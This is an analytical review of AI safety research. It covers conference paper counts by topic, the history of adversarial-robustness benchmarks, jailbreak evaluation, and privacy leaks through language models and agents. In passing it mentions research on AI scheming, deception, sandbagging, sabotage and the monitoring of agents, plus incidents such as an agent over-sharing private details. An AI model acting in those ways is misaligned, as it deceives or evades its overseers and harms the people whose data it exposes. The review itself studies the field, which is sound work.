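Hill and colleagues did not estimate the penalty for changing topic in AI safety, so applying their results to the field is an inference. A penalty is plausible there too, but it may hold the field back less than the figures for science as a whole suggest.

The measure works badly for machine learning, where most papers are published at conferences. Publication databases count each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Someone who cited only the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and then only the 2025 proceedings would get a pivot of 1 without changing topic. Preprints could cause the opposite error. A researcher who mostly cites papers on the preprint site arXiv might get a low pivot even after moving from image recognition to AI deception.

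Ten small fields show no pivot penalty, and the three largest of them are in computing: distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous category. Hill and colleagues suspect that conference proceedings are the reason. The larger computing fields do show the usual penalty, so my̶

 the best guess is that machine learning has one too, of unknown size.

Some direct evidence suggests that changing direction takes effort in machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, during the rise of deep learning, points to the time they needed to learn new methods. Losing that time may be a particular disadvantage in a field that moves quickly. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) puts the wait from submission to presentation at nearly seven months, long enough for some results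 on AI agents to go out of date.

Language models might be making it easier to change topic, since they can explain unfamiliar terms and write unfamiliar code. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracked 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. The average pivot shrank slightly over the decade to 2022 and then grew. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing moved more, but they had already done so before ChatGPT, so the tools can't fully explain the difference. The study didn't test whether the penalty for moving has fallen.

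A field can change direction without any of its existing researchers changing topic if enough new people join. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) examined computer science papers on arXiv from 2021 to 2025, when the number of active authors nearly doubled. By 2025, about two-thirds of active authors were new. New and returning authors together accounted for 113.8% of the net growth in output. The figure exceeds 100% because their papers also replaced those of people who had stopped publishing.

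Topics at NeurIPS changed in a similar way. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), language models grew from almost nothing to the conference's largest topic by 2025, while researchers kept publishing many papers on older subjects such as optimization.

Newcomers matter even more in AI safety because the field is young. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found only nine safety papers at three large conferences in 2019, and most of the growth since then has come from outside the established safety organisations. Very few of today's authors can have a long record in the subject.

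But "new to the topic" covers both beginners and people who have moved from elsewhere, and only the second group leaves earlier work behind. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, 2023) examined who wrote the wave of language-model papers that followed ChatGPT. About half of the first authors in 2023 had not previously published on language processing. Of these newcomers, 57% (roughly 28% of all first authors) had published in another field, and the rest (21% of all first authors) were apparently beginners.

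Many of the researchers who switched may not have moved far. Movva and colleagues found that authors without a background in language processing tended to apply language models to subjects they already knew, such as computer vision, software engineering and security. A security researcher who starts attacking chatbots, for example, can still use much of their old expertise. If safety research grew in the same way, it could expand much faster on problems that resemble its newcomers' earlier work than on problems that require them to start again.

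## What has published AI safety research been about?

Of the safety papers that Silva counted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, 72% were about interpretability (looking inside models), red-teaming (attacking them), or alignment training (training them to behave as people want). Only 1.3% were about four topics closer to what the field fears most: controlling a model that works against its developers, detecting scheming and deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

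A separate 2026 count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, puts the same four topics at 4.3%. Both figures are low, but one is more than three times the other, even though the two counts covered many of the same papers.

### How fast did safety research grow?

Of Silva's ten conferences, four are on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. The second project covered three of the machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

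| Year | Safety papers, Silva | Share of all papers | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 0.7% | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

The two projects' shares are close in every year both covered, and each share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. In Silva's data, safety overtook AI ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

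This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, for 2020 to 2025, the two projects used nearly the same set of about 41,000 papers from the three shared conferences. They also sorted the papers with language models from the same family, DeepSeek, which may make the same mistakes. But Silva also tried a model from another family on a sample of papers, and the two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, with a kappa of 0.89.

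The models agreed less on the next step, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 by removing those that mention safety or ethics only as a side note. Agreement was 0.46 on kappa and 0.79 on Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most papers get the same answer. A human reviewer looked at 34 papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's main model on 29.

The uncertainty affects the estimate of the field's size more than the estimate of its growth. Without the second step, safety papers would make up 4.6% of all papers over the six years instead of 3.1%, but their share would rise in much the same way.

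### Where the 2% figure came from

Before these counts, the usual figure for safety's share of AI research was 2%. It came from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field grew too.

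Semafor's report on the first ETO study put safety research at 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. China has since been catching up in volume. According to ETO, its output of safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States.

ETO's 2% and the 8.3% for 2026 are not directly comparable. ETO searched English-language research of every kind, not only leading conferences, and its definition includes explainability and bias. Its 2% figures also stop in 2023, just before the jump at the conferences.

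Studies can report similar shares of safety research while counting different kinds of papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found 2,874 papers purely about safety among 102,329 conference papers, or 2.8%, close to Silva's 3.1%. But only about a quarter of the safety papers that Silva matched from that study met the narrower definition. Another 31% fell under reliability and explainability, 32% under general machine learning, and the rest under ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

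### The main topics

The two 2026 counts used almost the same list of topics, so it is possible to compare them line by line.

| Topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
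| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 (0.9%) | 45 (1.9%) |
| Monitoring | 18 (0.8%) | 53 (2.3%) |

The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ greatly between the two columns, but together the two topics make up 25.2% of Silva's safety papers and 25.1% of the other project's. A paper about tricking a chatbot could reasonably go under either heading, and the two projects probably sorted such papers differently. The combined share of papers about attacks and resistance to them, about a quarter, is more reliable than the figure for either topic.

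In Silva's data, the share of safety papers about understanding models (interpretability and a little monitoring) fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The share about attacking, testing, training and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, and the share about agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Interpretability research grew quickly, but other topics grew faster. The percentages imply about 19 papers on understanding models in 2020 and more than 400 in 2025. The 2020 shares are unreliable, because with only 34 safety papers that year, a single paper moves a topic's share by about three points.

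In the second project's data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. This differs from the first project's results for those years, probably because Silva classed robustness work on narrow image models as reliability, not safety. Both projects show safety research moving towards language models, but they differ on what it moved away from.

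Interpretability was a popular topic in AI safety research long before chatbots. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for work up to 2019 and found that interpretability and explainability contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic. Much of that research was probably about older and simpler systems, since the technical safety papers appeared most often in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems.

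Juric and colleagues already questioned how useful explanations would be in the long run, because explanations come with no guarantee when a system or its user is adversarial. They considered value alignment the most important long-term topic, though it was not the most heavily researched.

### What kind of evidence do the papers use?

Silva also recorded each paper's methods and evidence. One paper can appear in several rows of this table.

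| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |

One automated metric is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. Researchers can calculate it in an afternoon and compare it with the next model's. A study of people using a product takes longer, and a study of a deployed system may need data that only the company has. By this count, only about 17 safety papers in six years drew on deployed systems.

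Observing users matters little for some research questions, such as how a model does arithmetic. It matters more for deployment-stage risks, which arise from how people use a system and may not show up in tests of the model alone. For example, a filter could block every attack in a benchmark and still fail in an office where staff have learned to switch it off.

Titles and abstracts probably understate how often researchers work with people, because they may not mention a small user study. But ethics abstracts have the same limitation, and they mentioned human studies about ten times as often as safety abstracts did.

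Safety abstracts also mention harms to people or social groups less often than ethics abstracts do (11.3% compared with 77.8%). Within safety, the figure is 2% for interpretability and 22% for red-teaming. Silva didn't count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophe, which lowers the safety figure. Whether a safety paper should name such harms is also part of the dispute over what safety means.

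### Twenty-eight papers or 101?

The two projects differ most, in relative terms, on the rarest topics.

| Topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

Silva found fewer papers than the other project, even though Silva's ten conferences include the other project's three, so the choice of conferences can't explain the difference.

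The extra years could explain some of the gap. If both projects had sorted papers in the same way, the second would have found at most 28 of these papers from 2020 to 2025, and at least 73 from 2019 and 2026. Since 2019 had only nine safety papers of any kind, at least 64 would be from 2026. That would be 6.4% of that year's safety papers, compared with at most 2.1% for 2020 to 2025. Such a jump is possible for topics this new, but it would be large for a single year.

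The different topic lists probably explain part of the gap too. Silva's list has nineteen topics, while the other has seventeen and leaves out harm and trustworthiness evaluations, where Silva put 91 papers, and auditing, where Silva put 13. A paper that tests whether a model gives harmful answers would fit under harm and trustworthiness evaluations, but a classifier using the shorter list might well have put it under dangerous-capability evaluations, where the gap is widest.

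Both projects also gave each paper one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model may count only as interpretability. Both counts could therefore leave out a good deal of work on deception.

Silva's accuracy checks don't settle the matter. The two models agreed on a paper's broad group 85% of the time (kappa 0.83), but there were only seven groups. The sample also had just 100 safety papers, not counting those focused on race. The four rare topics make up 1.3% of the field, so they would contribute about one paper to it.

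Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. Both counts support this for control and biological risk. But the conclusion is too strong for catastrophic risk in general, because other topics, such as scalable oversight, are relevant to the same dangers. Adding oversight, monitoring and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) to the four topics raises the total to 7.4% of safety papers in Silva's count and 13.9% in the other. Some work on interpretability and alignment training is also motivated by concern about a loss of control, but the counts don't separate it from the rest.

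### What the conference counts leave out

Silva left out workshops, preprints, company reports, journals, and the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A new test for dangerous capabilities could easily appear in one of those tracks.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives good reasons to leave preprints out: they haven't been peer reviewed, many later appear at a conference and would count twice, and finding all the relevant ones is impractical. But the exclusion probably affects some topics more than others. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that many interesting ideas in AI safety appeared only in preprints, blog posts and their comments. They also mentioned that MIRI, a research institute known for agent foundations, had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons.

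Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives an idea of what the conference counts miss. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and organised about 800 links. They found that much of OpenAI's public safety work was in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's entry includes *Agentic Misalignment*, on how language models could become insider threats, and *SHADE-Arena*, on sabotage by agents and ways to monitor it. Both subjects are close to the topics that rarely appear in the conference counts.

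The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 13 evaluation papers on deception, 7 on scheming and 9 on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. These 29 entries are about half as many as the 57 for red-teaming. Silva's data had about one paper on scheming or deception for every 30 on red-teaming.

The comparison is rough. Arb Research looked for work on future systems that might cause harm unintentionally, and mostly ignored misuse, so its list should contain more research on deception. Some papers may appear under two headings, and some may also have been at the conferences. The review covers a single year, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that researchers give deception more attention than the conference papers indicate. The evidence on biological risk is more limited, since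 the website lists only six evaluations of chemical and biological weapons knowledge.

Papers are also a poor guide to how many people work on a topic. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, adjust models after their initial training to make them behave well. It estimates that only 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge or abilities from a model, but lists 18 papers and posts on it for 2025. Staff who improve a product's behaviour may not need to publish anything.

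### Who writes the papers, and who pays?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also looked at who is behind the papers. It searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found links in about 600. The share of papers with a link fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available).

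The real figure is probably a little higher, since the project estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations, but that would not change the overall picture. A university group with a long record in safety would count as unconnected if neither it nor its funder was on the list, so a paper without a link isn't necessarily by someone new to safety or indifferent to it.

The ranking of organisations depends on whether one counts the papers they led or all the papers they contributed to. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often contribute to papers that other people lead.

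Authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's best-known funder, in far more papers than any other charitable funder. They thanked it in 120, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are still only about 5% of the safety papers the project could read.

Open Philanthropy has also funded some of the research that measures the field. It paid for Arb Research's review and, according to Semafor, gave more than $100 million to the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. There is no sign that the funding shaped the results. ETO's definition of safety covers much more than the existential risks that Semafor associates with Open Philanthropy's circle.

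## How did robustness research stay with small changes to images?

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in one count of safety papers for 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. Much of the work grew out of a 2013 discovery about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier mislabel it. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

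By mid-2018 well over fifty papers had studied defences, nearly all of them under the same limit on how much an attacker could change an image. Critics inside the field were already pointing out that they knew of no real attacker who had to stay within that limit. Researchers kept using it, partly because it made their results easy to score.

### A rule that made scoring easy

To test a classifier, researchers need to know the correct label for every image. If an attacker can submit any image, a person has to label each one, which is slow and expensive. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes a way to avoid this that he and two colleagues proposed in 2014. Researchers start with a labelled image and allow only changes too small to alter what it shows. A picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the original label still applies and a computer can check the classifier's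 answer.

The most common measure of a change is the largest difference it makes to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical limit is 8. If three pixels go from 100, 150 and 200 to 105, 143 and 208, the differences are 5, 7 and 8, and the change is allowed. If the last pixel went to 209, it wouldn't be. The score is then:

robust accuracy = test images the model gets right under every allowed change ÷ all test images

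Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers search for the most damaging ones. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 unchanged images correctly, but only 620 after the search, so its measured robust accuracy is 62%. A better search might cause errors on another 200 images and lower the figure to 42%. The published score is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and how close it is to the true figure depends on the quality of the search.

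A fixed rule and a single score also make a leaderboard possible. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) evaluated more than 120 image models with the same set of tests, so anyone with a new defence could see whether it beat the last one. The streetlight effect should draw researchers to a problem like this, where the data, method and measure were already in place.

Goodfellow called the rule a "toy game" and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He never presented it as a description of real attacks. He hoped that a solution to the toy problem would also work on other problems.

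### Who would attack this way?

Many papers that used the rule were presented as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for real attackers who would need to follow the rule. They sorted attackers by what each could submit to a system and tried to find a convincing example of each kind.

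| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A changed input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| A changed input that keeps the same content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone |

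The bounded-change rule fits the first row best, but not perfectly, because moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel usually counts as a large change under the rule even though it is hard to see.

The example these papers used most was a stop sign altered so subtly that a driverless car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs already blow down in the wind, so the car has to handle missing signs anyway.

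A defence can also make a system worse. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the number of mistakes on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who just submits ordinary images until one fails. Whether the trade is worth making depends on p, the share of images that come from attackers:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary images + p × accuracy under attack

Goodfellow calculated what share of images would have to come from attackers for two defences to be worth using on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was better than no defence only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of the images. The other was never the best choice, whatever the share. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that attackers keep their changes to each image within a set limit, so it probably overstates the defences' value.

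Gilmer and colleagues also tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the usual rule. When the team let the background change freely but kept the digits easy to read, the model got every image wrong. The best defences had learned to cope with the changes in the usual test, which gave them little protection against other kinds of change.

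Goodfellow partly defended the rule in the same paper. He thought that work on small changes could still be useful basic research and might later benefit security. The others didn't deny this, but they objected to papers that claimed to make systems secure and then tested them against a kind of attacker nobody had encountered in practice.

### What security teams saw

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared the research with what companies were dealing with. Researchers compute gradients to find the most damaging change. In a later talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said that among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, they had found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks.

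Of those 88 papers, 63% included tests on images and only 5% included tests on malware, phishing or network intrusions, where attackers are known to be active. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Just 52% of the papers concern attempts to make a model misclassify something, so the sample covers more than small changes to images. It shows a wider habit among researchers of studying what is easy to obtain.

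Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory by searching an incident database of more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then went to a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software had given uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Those 100 used simple visual tricks, some decades old.

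This is decent evidence that simple attacks are common, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones. If an attack worked perfectly, the software would confidently classify the page as safe, and the researchers would never examine it. They also acknowledge that they couldn't be certain how any given page was made. A 2026 paper on network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using such calculations, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese and adds no new search.

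Real systems also have more parts than the models studied in the papers. Facebook's spam defences had four layers, and the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack worked mainly in the last. Spammers typically couldn't tell which layer had blocked them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a larger system.

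Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reported that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, while almost 90% of the organisations in a survey said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Some had considered the threat and given it low priority. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, asked why he should prioritise it when so many more common attacks already succeeded. But interviews with developers found that most didn't understand the problem well enough to secure their systems, so companies' lack of interest is weak evidence that the risk was small or the research unnecessary.

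### When attention moved to language models

Chatbots gave the field a new target with real users, but they lacked most of what had made small changes to images convenient to study. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the new problems are also harder to define. The 2026 conference version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (LLMs are large language models).

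| | Small changes to images | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The wrong label | "Harmful" text, with no formal definition |
| What the attacker can do | Change each pixel by a limited amount | Write almost anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| What finds the strongest attacks | Automatic search | Often human experts |
| How researchers mark the result | Compare it with the known label | Often ask another language model |
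| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually | Often not, because companies update models without notice |

Attacks on images have to keep the new picture close to the original, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. Researchers had good reason to drop this limit for text requests, since instructions for building a bomb are harmful however someone asks for them. Limiting the wording would make the problem neater without making the answer any safer.

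Scores also became less reliable when there was no known right answer to check against. Many tests counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply was harmless. A defence that resembles the model doing the marking can also score almost perfectly while missing the same cases as that model.

Rando and colleagues worry about the worst case. Most models still produced harmful text under attack, and researchers had no dependable way to tell how much safer a new defence was. In their paper, Rando and colleagues include the opposing view that the field had finally turned to real problems, which are messy, and they accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general.

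### Did the narrow problem prepare researchers?

The best argument for the years spent on small changes is that they taught researchers how to test a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference and got past seven. With other re-tests included, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that turned out weaker than first reported.

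Those failures were easy to demonstrate because everyone had agreed on the rule. If a paper reported 62% and a later team got 42% under the same limit, the reported figure was wrong. The experience led researchers to expect a defence to be tested against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. This standard applies well beyond images. *RobustBench* applied it by inviting outside researchers to challenge its scores with attacks designed for a particular model.

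The standard and people who had helped to establish it were available when language models arrived. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote both the 2018 re-test and the 2025 critique. But not everybody applied the standard. Rando and colleagues found that some early defences for language models had again looked stronger in their original papers than they were.

Research on small changes to images taught people how to evaluate defences, but its technical methods carried over less well to chatbots. Automatic search for attacks is much weaker on text than on images, and the defences with mathematical guarantees needed a limit on what the attacker could do. The original image problem also remained largely unsolved after a decade. Researchers therefore had no defences ready for chatbots.

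It's hard to say whether a more realistic programme would have done better, though one did exist. Researchers on spam and malware had been studying real attackers for years, and in one case built a filter against a trick that spammers were using at the time. Gilmer and colleagues say that the work on small changes mostly developed without close ties to this older research. With closer ties, researchers might have learned the same caution about testing and also protected some real systems.

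### Fixation and useful abstraction

A simplified problem can be useful for a long time without being realistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the gap between people and machines as a reason to study robustness. A model can beat humans on ordinary pictures, yet do no better than guessing after a change that wouldn't trouble a person. Researchers can study why this happens without a real attacker. Carlini (2021) urged researchers to work on real systems, but in the same slides he wrote of new defences, "I care that we learn something new."

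Researchers become fixated on a definition when they keep using it, and keep making claims that depend on its realism, after others have given good reasons to doubt that realism. By 2018, researchers had published such doubts about small changes to images, along with evidence that the best solutions didn't carry over to other kinds of change. Researchers who then promised safer cars but tested only bounded changes to random photographs needed a new argument connecting the two. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard rule applied to vision models in use.

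The definition was still in use in November 2026, when *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* limited the attacker to a bounded change. The paper also aims to build models whose decisions people can understand, so that limit alone doesn't make it an example of fixation.

The number of papers doesn't show how common fixation is either. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has since used an automatic classifier to add 2,806 papers in just under a year. Many of the latest papers concern language models, robots and agents, so the field has moved on to new targets. But the list doesn't separate papers that use the bounded-change rule from the rest, or papers about security from those about how networks learn.

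Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether their purpose is security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge the work by that purpose. For security, they think it can be worth demonstrating an attack even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they would like more narrow, well-defined problems, including for language models. These could include studying only attacks of a fixed length. A defence that stopped those attacks would have passed a fair scientific test, but its developers would still have to show that it worked against attackers who write longer messages.

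## Has privacy research kept up with how language models are used?

Before chatbots arrived, privacy researchers, like robustness researchers, had a well-defined problem. They studied whether a model would repeat text from its training data. Mireshghallah (2025) recounts in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* that Nicholas Carlini presented this as a hypothetical danger in 2019 and demonstrated it in 2021 on GPT-2, an early language model.

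Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers kept focusing on this problem while people began giving models their emails, files and databases. Their count of papers supports part of the argument, since leading conferences had published very little on leaks through agents up to autumn 2025. Research on such leaks has grown quickly since then, but nobody seems to have measured whether its share of privacy research has grown too.

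### Five kinds of privacy incident

Mireshghallah and Li sort incidents by how the information gets out. Their paper and Mireshghallah's lectures give examples of each kind:

- Training-data leakage: a model repeats text it learned from. Researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, including a dozen pieces of personal information, for $200 in query fees.
- Direct chat leakage: a company exposes people's conversations, through poor security or terms that users didn't understand. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz Research found that anyone could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories.
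- Context leakage: a model passes material it is working with to the wrong person. In a December 2024 demonstration, OpenAI staff asked ChatGPT to write emails for a Secret Santa. The result told everyone about everyone else's gift, along with a reminder to keep the gifts a surprise.
- Attribute inference: in April 2025 people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and street corners, and ChatGPT often worked out where they were.
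- Attribute aggregation: ChatGPT's deep research feature, which gathers facts from across the web, found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name before they reset a password.

The victims of attribute inference and aggregation may never have used a language model, so better privacy settings on a chatbot wouldn't protect them.

### How the count worked

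Mireshghallah and Li gathered papers presented at eight conferences between 2016 and 2025: three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS), two on language processing (ACL and EMNLP) and three on security (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS). A language model, GPT-4.1, picked out the papers about the privacy of modern AI systems, leaving out those on older methods, such as logistic regression, and those that only used AI to solve general security problems. It then assigned each of the remaining 1,322 papers to one of the five kinds of incident.

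| Kind of incident | Share of papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | 48.4% | 640 |
| Direct chat leakage | 43.6% | 576 |
| Attribute inference | 5.8% | 77 |
| Context leakage, including through agents | 2.0% | 26 |
| Attribute aggregation | 0.2% | 3 |

The two researchers labelled 50 papers from each group of conferences to check the first step. The model's labels matched theirs on all the security and language papers and on 96% of the machine learning papers. On a further sample of 50, its labels for the kind of incident matched theirs 96% of the time.

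The 4% error rate is a rough estimate, based on two disagreements in 50 papers. At that rate, about 53 of the 1,322 papers would have wrong labels, twice as many as the context-leakage group contains. Even if all 53 belonged in that group, its share would rise only to 6.0%.

The results don't support one of Mireshghallah and Li's claims, that researchers are "fixating almost exclusively on verbatim memorization". Fewer than half the papers are in the training-data group, and that group covers much more than memorization. It includes membership inference, machine unlearning and attacks that steal a whole model, which may not reveal anything about a person.

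A smaller review, *Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025), found a similar pattern. It examined 45 studies from 2020 to 2025 and reports that 42 raised memorization as a risk and five raised prompt injection. This is weaker evidence, partly because the review's search terms did not mention agents or language models. Its totals also don't always match its own lists, which have all 45 studies under memorization, but the gap between memorization and prompt injection is far too wide for these mismatches to matter much.

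### Why these topics?

Mireshghallah and Li think the two largest groups dominate because large research communities had already formed around certain techniques. The main ones are differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records; federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving the data; and encrypted computation, which processes data without decrypting it.

Differential privacy has an exact definition. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result:

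chance of the result with a person's record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

The same must hold with the two chances swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding someone's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. A researcher can report ε next to a model's accuracy, and others can try to improve either figure. This makes progress easy to score, as the limit on pixel changes does in robustness research.

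Leaks through agents are harder to score because somebody has to decide which disclosures are acceptable before testing a model, and reasonable people may disagree. Researchers usually judge these leaks by contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist but not to an employer.

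The streetlight effect is therefore a plausible explanation, but Mireshghallah and Li didn't test it, and the differences between conferences are only weak evidence for it. Attribute inference, context leakage and attribute aggregation together made up 4.4% of privacy papers at the machine learning conferences, 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences. Machine learning researchers may rely more on established techniques. But the differences may also arise because researchers at language conferences have more reason to study language models, while machine learning conferences cover every kind of model.

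Most of the papers behind the combined figure come from machine learning conferences, which must have supplied between 60% and 77% of them for the overall share to be 8%. Privacy is also a major subject at these conferences. Silva found that it accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML.

### Does a small share mean the field was late?

The 2.0% pools a whole decade, so it doesn't show how fast attention moved towards agents. Mireshghallah and Li show how the total number of privacy papers grew each year, but they don't give yearly shares for each kind of incident, so readers have to estimate the recent share.

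Privacy research grew strongly over the decade, so 2024 and 2025 almost certainly account for more than a fifth of the papers (a fifth is about 264). Even if all 26 papers on context leakage came from those two years, they would make up less than 10% of the privacy papers from that period, so their recent share was probably higher than 2% but still small.

The count also ended too early to include all of 2025. Mireshghallah and Li finished their paper by 2 October, before that year's EMNLP in November and NeurIPS in December. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to respect privacy, cites one relevant study from each conference: *Privacy in Action*, on agents' privacy failures and how to reduce them, and *AgentDAM*, on leaks by agents that browse the web. The count probably missed both, and a few omissions make a difference in a group of only 26 papers.

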